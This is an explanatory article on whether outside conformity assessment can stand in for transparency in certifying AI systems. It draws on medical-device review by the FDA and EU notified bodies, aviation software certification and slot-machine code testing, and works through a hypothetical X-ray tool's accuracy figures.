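# Can third-party conformity assessment substitute for transparency in certifying AI systems?

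## What conformity assessment and transparency are

Conformity assessment is the checking of a product, a process or an organisation against requirements that somebody stated beforehand. Makers of lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices must all go through some form of it before they may sell in the European Union. Transparency, in debates about AI, means the disclosure of information on how a system works and on how its developer built, trained and tested it. (The developer is the company that makes the system and answers for it, a "manufacturer" or "provider" in some laws.)

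A product can pass a conformity assessment without being transparent to the people who use it. A hospital may rely for years on an insulin pump, or on a program that analyses scans, although nobody there has read its code. Regulators call the scan program software as a medical device because it serves a medical purpose without being part of any hardware. In both cases the hospital trusts an outside body that examined the product and vouched for it. Critics of AI developers often ask for much more, such as published code, training data or safety documents. Whether AI models warrant this different treatment depends on what a certificate attests to and why people want transparency.

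### Who does the checking

The field's vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the term as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The object being assessed can be a product, a design, a body of data, a claim, a person or a whole company.

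In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. In a third-party assessment, the checker is a person or organisation that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. The category depends on who controls the assessment. ISO/IEC point out that a consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its direction is still doing first-party work. Outside experts who probe an AI model under the developer's direction are therefore performing a first-party assessment, even if it is publicly described as something else.

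Governments are hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users, whereas *Learn the Basics*, an older web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats government as a fourth kind of assessor with its own role. In looser usage, a regulator that reviews products itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices, is a third party because it is neither maker nor buyer. The looser usage is more helpful for questions of secrecy, because agencies and private laboratories both see files that the public does not. In this sense, auditors, evaluators, test laboratories and reviewing agencies are all assessors.

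An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirements, and if it does, issues a statement saying so. This statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it about its own product, and certification if a third party issues it. A certificate is the document that records a certification. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. A certifier may repeat its checks to keep a certificate valid, and may suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

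A certificate covers no more than the standard behind it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord.

The same primer distinguishes design standards from performance standards, which matters a great deal for closed products. A design standard for a water pipe might require copper of a certain gauge and diameter. A performance standard would specify the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, and would leave the material and manufacturing method to the maker. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards because they do not impede innovation. They also let a maker keep much of its method secret, since the laboratory can test a sample of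 pipe without knowing how it was made.

A pressure test works for a pipe because everyone knows what a pipe is for. Assessors examine a product against its intended purpose ("intended use" in US law), which covers the use, users and conditions the developer specifies. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and other companies build it into many products. It is much harder to say what test would be equivalent for such a model, or to be sure that a standard for it has not left out something important.

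### The chain behind a certificate

The system that gives certificates their meaning is most explicit in the European Union. Legislators write essential requirements into law, usually in broad terms. The European Commission then asks standards bodies to work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. A developer that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The developer also prepares technical documentation, a file on the product's design, risks, data and tests. After the assessment, it signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

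Manufacturers often perform the conformity assessment themselves, according to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies. Where legislators want a third party, the assessment is done by a notified body, a private or public organisation designated by an EU state. The European Commission requires notified bodies to be independent and impartial, employ competent staff, carry insurance and keep what they learn confidential. Manufacturers may choose any notified body with the right designation, so these bodies compete for customers.

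Notified bodies examine different things under different procedures. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes the procedures from which EU legislators choose. They range from the manufacturer alone vouching for design and production to a notified body assessing the company's entire quality system and the product's design. In between, a notified body examines a specimen or a technical design, or tests samples from the production line. For medical software, notified bodies have long insisted on examining the quality system because nobody can test software exhaustively. A software certificate therefore already depends in good part on confidence in how the developer works, and only partly on how the finished program performed in tests.

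A public notifying authority in each country designates the assessors, and accreditation bodies verify their competence at intervals. Market surveillance authorities look for unsafe products already on sale. In many sectors, developers must also carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a product's performance and harms after release. The Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), describes these arrangements as a "quality chain" in which one weak or missing link puts the whole at risk. The product depends on the testing, the testing on the assessors, the assessors on those who control them, and the entire system on market surveillance.

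Standards are the part of AI conformity assessment most visibly under strain. A European standard takes six years on average to develop, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed measures that it expects to cut this to four years, but Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to them. Even four years is several generations of AI models. When AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, revised its guide to conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act in December 2025, it was still waiting for the harmonised standards on which much of the procedure relies. Where standards are missing, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Without either, assessors can check a system only against the law's broad wording, which they may interpret differently.

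### Transparency to whom, and of what

A description of an AI system as transparent is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Public disclosure gives everyone information about the system, while confidential access gives it only to an assessor or regulator, who must keep it secret. Users are a third audience. A hospital, for example, needs to know what a device is for, how often it errs and when not to trust it, but does not need the design files.

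Legal scholars call the middle arrangement "qualified transparency." Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, traces it to the work of Frank Pasquale, who argued that agencies should be able to look inside advanced technologies while protecting their owners' intellectual property. Margot Kaminski's related proposal would give a board of technical experts the source code and training data, and let them interview the data scientists who designed the system. Most schemes for certifying AI without publishing it rely on some version of this idea, and Söderlund argues that the AI Act puts qualified transparency into effect.

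The choice of audience has legal consequences because most AI companies protect their systems as trade secrets. Under EU law, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information therefore ends the protection permanently, but disclosing it to an authority bound by a duty of confidence does not. Söderlund grants that there are good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a published system, users could learn to game it, and details might expose people whose data was used in training. But companies have also used secrecy to hide unrepresentative data, programming errors and data they had no permission to collect, and an outsider cannot tell from a refusal to disclose which kind of reason the company has.

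The object of disclosure varies as much as the audience. A developer might disclose:

- the source code, meaning the instructions that programmers wrote;
- the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does;
- the training data from which the network learned them;
- the results of tests, including the ones that went badly;
- its safety procedures, such as who may stop a release and on what grounds.

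These come in any combination. Some companies publish their weights but withhold their data, and others release test results while keeping the weights private. How much access an assessor should have is a separate dispute, and the labels "open" and "closed" are too coarse to settle it.

### Why the code of a neural network says so little

For ordinary software, the source code is the natural thing to ask for. If an insulin pump must refuse any dose above a set limit, a programmer wrote that rule in the code. A competent reader can find the line, check that the comparison is the right way round, and trace what happens when a sensor fails. Reading the code will not catch everything, but the pump's behaviour follows from text that people wrote and can read.

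A neural network also has source code, which is often short. The code multiplies the inputs by certain numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats this over many layers. It contains nothing about doses, loans or bomb-making. The network's response to a given input depends on the weights, which no programmer chose. An automatic procedure adjusted them repeatedly until the outputs fitted the training data. Two models can run on identical code and behave quite differently because their developers trained them on different data. The pump's limit is written in one line of code, but a large model has billions of weights, and there is no line where anyone could check a rule such as "refuse dangerous requests".

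Söderlund distinguishes legal from technical opacity. Legal opacity comes from trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements, and can make even a simple decision tree a black box. Technical opacity comes from complexity, which in deep neural networks often exceeds what people, including the developers, can understand. Confidential access removes legal opacity for the assessor, but neither it nor publication reduces technical opacity.

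"Certified without seeing the code" therefore means something different for a product like the pump than for a language model. The pump's assessor could have answered many of its questions by reading the code, and could still ask for it in case of doubt. Reading a language model's code would have answered few of the assessor's questions, so not seeing it matters less than it sounds, but the assessor has no equivalent text to consult instead. It has to rely on tests, experiments with the weights, and evidence about the data and the development process, all of which take more time and more cooperation from the developer than reading does.

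### What transparency is for

People who call for transparency want at least five different things from it:

1. to find defects that the developer missed or preferred not to look for;
2. to deter carelessness, since a company that expects scrutiny takes more trouble;
3. to inform users, who must decide whether a product suits their purpose and how far to rely on it;
4. to let affected people contest decisions, such as the refusal of a loan or a benefit;
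5. to let others learn, so that researchers, competitors and regulators need not rediscover each fault for themselves.

Whether conformity assessment can substitute for transparency is five separate questions, and their answers can differ. Finding defects depends more on skill and access than on a large audience, so a well-equipped assessor might do better at it than the public.

Whether an assessment deters misconduct depends on what happens after it. Söderlund retells Pasquale's account of a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services. The agency recommended a suit, then closed the case before it reached court and gave the public only a short statement. Outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had been weak or the commissioners had yielded to pressure. The European Commission pursued similar allegations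 and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

A certificate informs users, and Carnahan and Phelps call conformity assessment a means of communication in the marketplace. For this to work, they say, users must know which aspects of the product the assessor evaluated and which it left out. A scheme that keeps the product secret must still publish the criteria it assesses the product against. Following rulings of the European Court of Justice, the Commission's 2026 proposal would go further by guaranteeing free access to standards developed under EU law.

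Contesting a decision is harder to delegate to a third party. Someone refused a loan wants to know whether the system erred in their case, which a certificate of good average performance can't show. EU data protection law gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but trade secrets limit that right. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, whom Söderlund cites, suggested that a trusted third party could examine individual decisions in confidence. This is workable, but the third party would be closer to an ombudsman than to a product certifier, who examines a type of device once and seldom hears from the people it affects.

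A duty of confidence limits what others can learn from an assessment, because it stops the assessor from publishing its findings. Notified bodies must still share some information with their notifying authority, market surveillance authorities and one another, but they have no such duty to university researchers or rival developers.

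## What medical-device regulators check without reading the code

Medical regulators have approved software for decades while bound to keep developers' submissions confidential. A developer that wants to sell a diagnostic program in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a file that patients and competitors never see, and the agency later publishes at most a summary of its decision. The FDA's current public guidance on what the file should contain for software, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), replaced a 2005 document and does not list source code.

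The guidance is not binding. A developer may offer different evidence if it satisfies the law, and the FDA describes the list as the minimum it generally needs, so its reviewers may ask for more.

### Three routes to the US market

How much a developer must prove depends on the regulatory route. Most moderate-risk devices go through premarket notification, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The developer names a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that its own is substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the developer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, as the FDA explains in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). Because the new device is judged against the predicate, a mediocre predicate lowers the standard it must meet. Most 510(k)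 submissions contain no clinical trial.

A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the developer can make a De Novo request, and the FDA decides whether general rules, together with "special controls" written for that type of device, would keep it acceptably safe and effective. A successful request creates a new category, and later products can cite the first one as their predicate. In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Other companies have since obtained 510(k) clearance for their own triage programs.

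The highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA). The developer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and the FDA normally inspects the factory before it decides.

### What goes into the software file

The FDA expects more software documentation for devices whose faults could do more harm. It asks for "Enhanced" documentation where a software failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury to a patient, user or bystander. Developers must assess this risk before accounting for safeguards, so an alarm that would catch the fault does not reduce the documentation expected. They must consider foreseeable misuse and poor cybersecurity, but not purely hypothetical dangers. The agency also expects Enhanced documentation for certain blood-bank products, and for Class III devices and drug-device combinations unless the developer can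 justify less. "Basic" documentation is enough for everything else.

Among the guidance's 27 examples, a forehead thermometer needs only Basic documentation, while a ventilator, a pacemaker or an infusion pump needs Enhanced. Two products that resemble today's medical AI also need Enhanced documentation: a program that screens retinal images for disease and an alarm that warns intensive-care staff of sepsis. But a program that tracks eye movements to help assess concussion needs only Basic, because its developer offers it only as an aid, and only for mild injuries. A developer that claims less for its product can therefore be required to submit less evidence.

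| Item in the file | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation level | The level chosen, with reasons | Same |
| Software description | Functions, users, inputs, outputs and platforms; for AI, also methods and training data | Same |
| Risk management file | Plan, assessment and report | Same |
| Requirements specification | What the software must do | Same |
| Architecture | Diagrams of the modules, their connections and the flow of data | Same |
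| Design specification | Stays with the developer | How the software carries out each requirement |
| Development and maintenance practices | A summary, or a declaration of conformity to parts of the standard IEC 62304 | The summary plus complete plans, or a declaration covering more of the standard |
| Testing | A summary of all tests, with full protocols and reports for the whole system | Also full protocols and reports for single units and their integration |
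| Version history | Tested versions, with dates and changes | Same |
| Known bugs | Each unresolved bug, its effect and the reason for leaving it | Same |

In the risk file, the developer lists every hazard it can foresee, with its causes, severity and countermeasures. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of a software fault with much confidence, so the FDA suggests that developers may have to assume the fault will happen and focus on its consequences. It prefers that they eliminate hazards through design. If they can't, they should add protective measures such as automatic shut-offs, and rely on written warnings only as a last resort.

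Approved software can still have defects, and a developer may sell a program with known bugs if it lists them and explains why they are tolerable. Reviewers use the version history to connect the evidence to the product. In a webinar transcribed in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), Aneesh Deoras, who heads an FDA team for cardiac devices, explained that reviewers often come across a test from two years earlier and have to ask what the software was at the time.

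Only a few of the questions concern machine learning. The developer should state which methods it used, whom the training data came from, how, when and where it collected the data, and what it did about bias and other limitations. Several commenters had complained that the draft contained little about AI.

The guidance describes source code as something for the developer to examine, through activities such as code inspections and walkthroughs, when verifying its own work. When a webinar participant raised a concern about a passage on tracing test cases to source code, Justin Post, an FDA policy analyst, replied, "We're looking at documentation. We're not looking at source code." Post added that reviewers who "start to see some issues" can request more information.

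### How traceability stands in for reading

The reviewer's main substitute for the code is a trail of references through the file. A real fault shows how it works. In the FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on infusion pumps, which push drugs or nutrients into a patient at a set rate, the agency described a pump that sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two. A nurse who typed 10 could get 100. A developer guarding against this might leave the following trail (the details are hypothetical):

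1. The risk file lists a hazard: an overdose because the keypad registers a keystroke twice.
2. The requirements specification states that the pump must ignore a repeated signal from the same key within a fixed fraction of a second, and must ask the user to confirm the dose.
3. The design specification names the module that does this and describes how.
4. A unit test feeds that module double signals, an integration test connects it to the keypad, and a system test has someone program a dose on the finished pump.
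5. Each test report gives the result the developer expected, the result it got, and a pass or fail.

Each item carries an identifier, so the reviewer can trace a hazard to its tests and back. This lets the reviewer spot a hazard without a countermeasure or a requirement that nobody tested. Finding such gaps takes engineering judgement but no knowledge of the programming language. The 2005 guidance asked for a separate document setting out these links. The FDA stopped asking for it in 2023, and reviewers now follow the links through the risk file and the other documents. Post explained that, at a minimum, they want to see each requirement matched to a test.

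This method can catch missing requirements, which someone who reads only the code could easily overlook. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) reviewed what computer scientists knew about faulty devices and traced the problems largely to a failure to apply well-known engineering techniques, above all in specifying requirements and analysing how people use the device. For example, if nobody thought of double keystrokes when specifying a pump, the code may carry out the bad specification perfectly. A reviewer who has seen other pumps fail may notice that the requirement is absent.

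But the trail consists of the developer's own records. A hazard that neither the developer nor the reviewer thought of won't appear in it. A company could also write the documents afterward to fit what its programmers had built, and the FDA warns that files assembled long after the work cast doubt on the developer's control of its design process. Even an honest and complete trail covers only the inputs the developer chose to test. On its page about pump software research, the FDA acknowledges that assessing the development process gives "only indirect insight" into the software's quality. It adds that comprehensive testing of a whole system is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest products.

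For a neural network, the trail from requirement to test lacks a design specification. A requirement might read "flag collapsed lungs with a sensitivity of at least 90%", and a test can show whether the program meets it. But nobody can write the specification that should explain how the program recognises a collapsed lung, because that depends on weights that no engineer chose. The developer can still document the training data and procedure, and can trace the ordinary software around the network in the usual way. For the network itself, however, the final test has to provide most of the evidence that design documents, code reviews and unit tests would help provide for a conventional pump.

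### What the three standards add

Three international standards lie behind this file, and regulators in many countries rely on them.

IEC 62304 covers software from planning and design through testing, release and maintenance. Its requirements increase with the harm a failure could cause. Class B covers software that could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C covers software that could cause death or serious injury. These classes do not map exactly onto the FDA's two levels, and Deoras advised developers to assess each separately. A company may declare conformity to the relevant clauses of IEC 62304 instead of describing its practices. The reviewer accepts this first-party statement unless something in the file casts doubt on it.

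Under the risk-management standard ISO 14971, developers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so developers set their own criteria. The FDA wants these written down before the first evaluation so that nobody can adjust the threshold to suit the result.

ISO 13485 applies to the whole company. It governs, for example, how the company trains staff, chooses suppliers, controls documents and handles complaints.

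None of the three standards specifies how accurate a diagnostic program must be. They regulate how people work, so they are neither design standards nor performance standards in the sense that the NIST primer illustrates with a water pipe. A company could follow all three conscientiously and still produce a mediocre classifier, though it would have had to document and justify that performance. To assess accuracy, the reviewer has to turn to special controls, the predicate's results and clinical evidence.

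### Inspecting the company

An inspector on the premises can choose which records to examine, whereas a reviewer at a desk sees the documents that the developer selected. For example, the inspector can pull a complaint from the records, ask which software change it led to, and then ask for the tests of that change and the name of whoever approved it. Such inspections are the main check on whether the documents describe what the developer does in practice.

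The rules for these inspections changed on February 2, 2026, when a new Quality Management System Regulation replaced a decades-old US rule, as Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) recounts. The regulation makes ISO 13485 part of US law by reference. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar when taken as a whole, so a well-run company should not have had to rebuild its quality system. But the new regulation does widen inspectors' confidential access. The old rule exempted internal audit reports from routine inspection and the new one does not, so inspectors can now read what a company's own auditors found wrong.

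On the same day, the FDA retired its old inspection technique and merged its general inspection programme for device makers with its programme for premarket approval (PMA) products, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) question-and-answer page. Mullen and Baumhardt (2026) note in *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* that the new risk-based approach applies to pre-approval, routine post-approval and for-cause inspections.

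The timing of inspections is a weak point. Most 510(k) devices reach the market without an inspection for that submission, so the first hospital may install a product before anyone from the FDA has compared the file with the company's records. Infusion pumps became an exception in 2014, when the FDA responded to a rise in serious recalls by warning manufacturers that it might inspect them before clearance and might withhold clearance based on what it found.

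### When the FDA has looked at code

Infusion pumps are also where the agency came closest to making code part of its review. After receiving about 56,000 reports of adverse events in five years, it concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering. In 2010 it wrote to manufacturers and offered to have its own experts analyse their pump software before the formal review began, but manufacturers could decline.

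The experts used static analysis, in which one program examines another's source code without running it. The program traces the possible paths through the code and looks for patterns that suggest a mistake. A typical example is a buffer overflow, where the software writes past the memory it has reserved and destroys other data. A modern pump's software may exceed 100,000 lines, and ordinary testing exercises only a small share of the paths through it.

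In its 2014 pump guidance, the FDA asked for much more than it now does for software in general. It said manufacturers should supply a static analysis of all the software in the pump. For every known bug, they should give its location in the code, explain how to fix it, and show that they have searched the rest of the code for the same mistake. If a pump recommends doses, they should write out the algorithm in symbols and define each parameter. The FDA still did not ask for the source code itself, only for the results of the manufacturer's own close reading of it.

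The same guidance recommended a safety assurance case, a structured argument that the device is safe enough for its intended purpose. The manufacturer makes a claim, for example that a keypad fault will not cause the pump to deliver an overdose. It supports the claim with evidence such as test data, and argues why that evidence supports the claim and how reliable it is. Reviewers can then challenge the reasoning directly, whereas a conventional file can leave them to infer why the test reports show that the device is safe. FDA reviewers check these arguments against reports of problems with pumps already in use.

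FDA investigators have read code after devices failed. The agency can investigate for itself if a manufacturer's explanation of a serious failure looks inadequate. In an article excerpted in GrammaTech's *FDA’s Use of CodeSonar® Detailed in Embedded Systems Design*, Raoul Jetley of the FDA and Paul Anderson of the software company GrammaTech wrote that the only way to trace some software faults had historically been to go through the source by hand, which was very difficult for an outsider with no prior knowledge of the program. Static analysis made this easier. According to NASA's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011), FDA investigators used GrammaTech's static analysis tool, CodeSonar, to help find out why a widely used infusion pump had malfunctioned. Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* reports that the agency also used the tool to try to improve its surveillance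 of devices already on sale.

*Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects*, in Medical Design Briefs, reports that the agency does not usually assess code directly because its resources are limited. *CDRH Software Forensics Lab*, in The Gray Sheet, reported that the FDA's device centre had invested heavily in a laboratory to investigate software faults, and hoped that manufacturers would bear the cost in future by catching them before sale. Much of this history comes from the company that sells the tool or from trade articles close to it, so its praise for static analysis should be discounted somewhat. Jetley told Medical Device Network that the FDA encourages the technique but will not mandate it, since manufacturers may verify their software by any means that assures safety and effectiveness.

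The FDA's practice therefore only weakly supports the idea that assessors don't need to see inside a product. The agency leaves the code with the developer because reading it takes a lot of work and the developer knows it better. It asked for more detail about the code when pumps kept failing, and examined the code itself when it distrusted an explanation.

### What a European notified body does

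In the European Union, a private notified body does much of this work. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lets developers self-certify most products in the lowest risk class and requires a notified body to assess the others. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

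Under the most common procedure, the notified body audits the developer's quality system on site and assesses the technical documentation. For software, this documentation must describe the design and development process and summarise the results of verification, validation and testing. As in the United States, the law does not list source code among the required contents, but the notified body may demand further tests or evidence. The notified body reads the documentation for every Class III device, but for most products in Classes IIa and IIb it reads only a sample, covering at least one representative device for each category or group. A program can therefore be certified without anyone outside the developer having read its documentation.

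The notified body must return to audit the company at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must also visit the developer's or a supplier's premises unannounced and test a sample of devices. Unannounced visits were conceived for factories, where a manufacturer might switch to a cheaper plastic once the auditors have left. Copies of a program do not vary in this way, so for software it is more useful to ask without warning which version customers are running today, whether it matches the certified one, and where the records of the latest changes are.

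A European certificate lasts at most five years before the notified body must reassess the product, whereas a 510(k) clearance doesn't expire. European auditors also inspect the company before it can sell the device, which the FDA often doesn't do. But the FDA reviews a file for every device that needs clearance, and its reviewers see competing products from across the industry. The FDA is also a public agency, while a notified body depends on the developers who choose and pay it.

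### A hypothetical X-ray tool

The 2023 software guidance does not cover clinical testing, which has its own rules. Manufacturers usually test a program that reads images by running it on stored scans for which experts have already established the right answer.

Suppose a company has built a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The company tests it on 300 scans that do show a collapsed lung, and the tool flags 276 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 276 ÷ 300, or 92%. A different 300 cases would have given a slightly different figure, so this estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 95%. If the company had committed in its protocol to a lower end above 80%, the tool has passed. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would take about 2,800 cases.

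An assessor can check all of this without seeing the tool's code or weights, but does need access to the developer's data records. Only those records can show whether any of the 300 scans, or other scans of the same patients, were also in the training data. If they were, the tool may have done well partly because it was trained on them. The assessor should also ask who determined that the 300 cases were collapsed lungs. If radiologists identified them by eye from the same X-rays, the test leaves out the collapsed lungs that radiologists overlook, and the 92% applies only to cases that people can already find.

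The interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled, and it assumes that future patients will resemble those in the test. Suppose 40 of the 300 scans came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, and the tool found 32 of those and 244 of the other 260. Its sensitivity is then 94% on fixed machines and 80% on portable ones, though with so few portable scans the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The overall figure of 92% doesn't show this difference. An assessor with the full results can ask for the breakdown, but it can't show how the tool performs on a type of scanner that was not in the test, or on children if every patient was an adult.

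The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on the setting. Suppose the company also ran the tool on 1,000 scans without a collapsed lung, and it wrongly flagged 100 of them. In the test, 276 of 376 flags were correct, or 73%. In a hospital where 2 scans in 100 show a collapsed lung, the tool would correctly flag 184 out of 10,000 scans, miss 16 and raise 980 false alarms, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct. The tool's error rates are the same in both places, but the hospital's radiologists may learn to ignore it.

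Reading the code would not have answered any of these questions about other patients, machines and hospitals. The developer could answer some of them before approval by testing at hospitals that supplied no training data, and an assessor can insist on that. Stored images cannot show how radiologists behave once the tool reorders their work, or whether patients whose scans it missed wait dangerously long.

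## What certifiers of other closed products check, from aircraft to slot machines

The FDA leaves most source code with the developer, but certifiers of other closed products often see it. The assessor of a Nevada slot machine receives all of its code, and the assessor of an autopilot may ask for any of it, though gamblers and passengers can't read the code themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite such arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing* when they argue that AI companies could open their files to outside experts. They note that companies in many industries already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. How much assessors see, and what they do with it, varies greatly by product.

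### Aircraft software

An aviation authority must approve each new type of aircraft. Manufacturers generally follow DO-178C, a standard from the US non-profit RTCA, for the onboard software. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first edition to 1981 and the current one to 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to meet its rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Europe's regulator has nearly identical guidance.

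DO-178C sorts software by the worst that a failure could do, and gives the developer more objectives to meet as the stakes rise.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to some of those on board | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
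| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

A typical objective is that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. At Level A, someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives, but that person may work for the same company.

The last column of the table describes structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. Take an invented rule: the spoilers on the wings rise if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has either set the engines to idle or selected reverse thrust. One test in which the spoilers rise covers the statement that raises them. Level B needs a second test, in which they stay down. Level A also requires proof that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, and four tests are enough:

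1. On the ground, engines idle, no reverse thrust: the spoilers rise.
2. In the air, otherwise the same: they stay down, so being on the ground matters.
3. On the ground, engines not idle, no reverse thrust: they stay down, so idling matters.
4. On the ground, engines not idle, reverse thrust selected: they rise, so reverse thrust matters.

Developers must derive these tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests did not run. Such code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for. This measure, called code coverage, is nearly useless for a neural network, which runs the same code on every input. The first test covers almost all of the code, and further tests add little coverage.

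The developer sends the authority only a few documents, chiefly a plan, an index of the exact software configuration and a final summary, but must make everything else available on request, including the code. By long-standing practice, reviewers examine a project in up to four stages: after planning, during development, during testing and at the end. In the middle stages they pick some requirements and trace each one through the design to the lines of code and the tests. An FDA reviewer does the same tracing on paper, but an aviation reviewer can also open the code. Reviewers read only a small part of the program, but the developer doesn't know which requirements they will pick, so it has a reason to keep all of them in order.

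The FAA may choose not to take part in the software review. The developer can then count the objectives for dealing with the certifier as met once it has produced the required records. Company engineers acting on the agency's behalf do much of the remaining checking, an arrangement that was heavily criticized after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

When developers modify approved software, they must analyse which parts the change affects and test those again. Before reusing old software in a new aircraft, they must review its service record and resolve any safety problems. The public can read a data sheet on each approved aircraft type and any later safety directives, but cannot read any of the software file.

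### Gambling machines

Gambling regulators demand much more. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new slot machine in Nevada first needs a certificate from a private laboratory registered with the state. The state's own technical staff then check the submission and may require a trial in a casino, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). The manufacturer pays for both reviews. The state charges $200 an hour to review a new machine and requires at least $13,000 in advance.

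One of these private laboratories is Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020) asks for all of the source code, with comments clear enough for a reader who doesn't know the platform, and a history of who changed each module, when and why. A manufacturer could still hand over innocent code and ship machines that run something else. The laboratory guards against this as follows:

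1. It compiles the source code itself, turning it into a program the machine can run, or watches the manufacturer do so.
2. It calculates a signature from the result, a short string that in practice changes if anything in the file changes.
3. It compares this with the signature of the program that the manufacturer submitted.
4. It records the matching signature in its report.
5. Inspectors calculate the signature of the software on a machine in a casino and compare it with the one on record.

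The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires the testing laboratory to attest that the code it reviewed produced "materially identical software" to the program it tested. The laboratory signs its certification under penalty of perjury. It must keep manufacturers' information confidential, but the state has access to its premises at all times.

Part of this procedure would work for AI. Anyone with access to the server can calculate the signature of a file of weights, so it is technically easy to check whether a company is running the model that an assessor examined. Rebuilding the model would be harder. A laboratory can compile a slot machine's program at little cost, but training a large model again would cost about as much as the first time, and tiny differences in the order of calculation would normally produce different weights.

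GLI's engineers check the random number generator by studying its code and running statistical tests on its output. In GLI's example of a game that draws five numbers between 1 and 49, the manufacturer supplies 51 million draws. It also has to supply the source code of the program that collected them, so that GLI can confirm the program draws numbers in the same way as the real game. The rules of Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, also require reviewers to rule out any code that could interfere with proper operation, such as a cheat or a hidden "Easter egg".

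The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) also require each machine to verify its own programs whenever someone switches it on, resets it or opens its door, and to block play if they don't match the approved copies. Inspectors can request the same check at any time. The standard still relies on SHA-1, a method of calculating signatures that researchers broke in 2017 by constructing two different files with the same signature. Nevada also requires a second version of the check that mixes in a key, which makes such a pair of files much less useful to a cheat. Checking many machines by hand can be slow, according to a GLI (2023) white paper on a terminal designed for the task.

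Some Nevada machines reward skill, so a laboratory can't calculate their exact payout in advance. These machines must compare their actual payout with the theoretical one every 10,000 games and shut down if the two differ by more than four percentage points three times in a row.

These checks suit a product that seldom changes. GLI asks for the whole program's source code again for every software modification. Nevada requires written approval before a manufacturer alters anything that affects play, but exempts artwork and sound unless the player needs them to understand the game. Online gambling is closer to a hosted AI model because the program runs on servers and the player never has a copy. In the July 2026 draft of its standard for online gambling, GLI (2026) expects companies to provide access to their source code and to a test environment equivalent to the real one.

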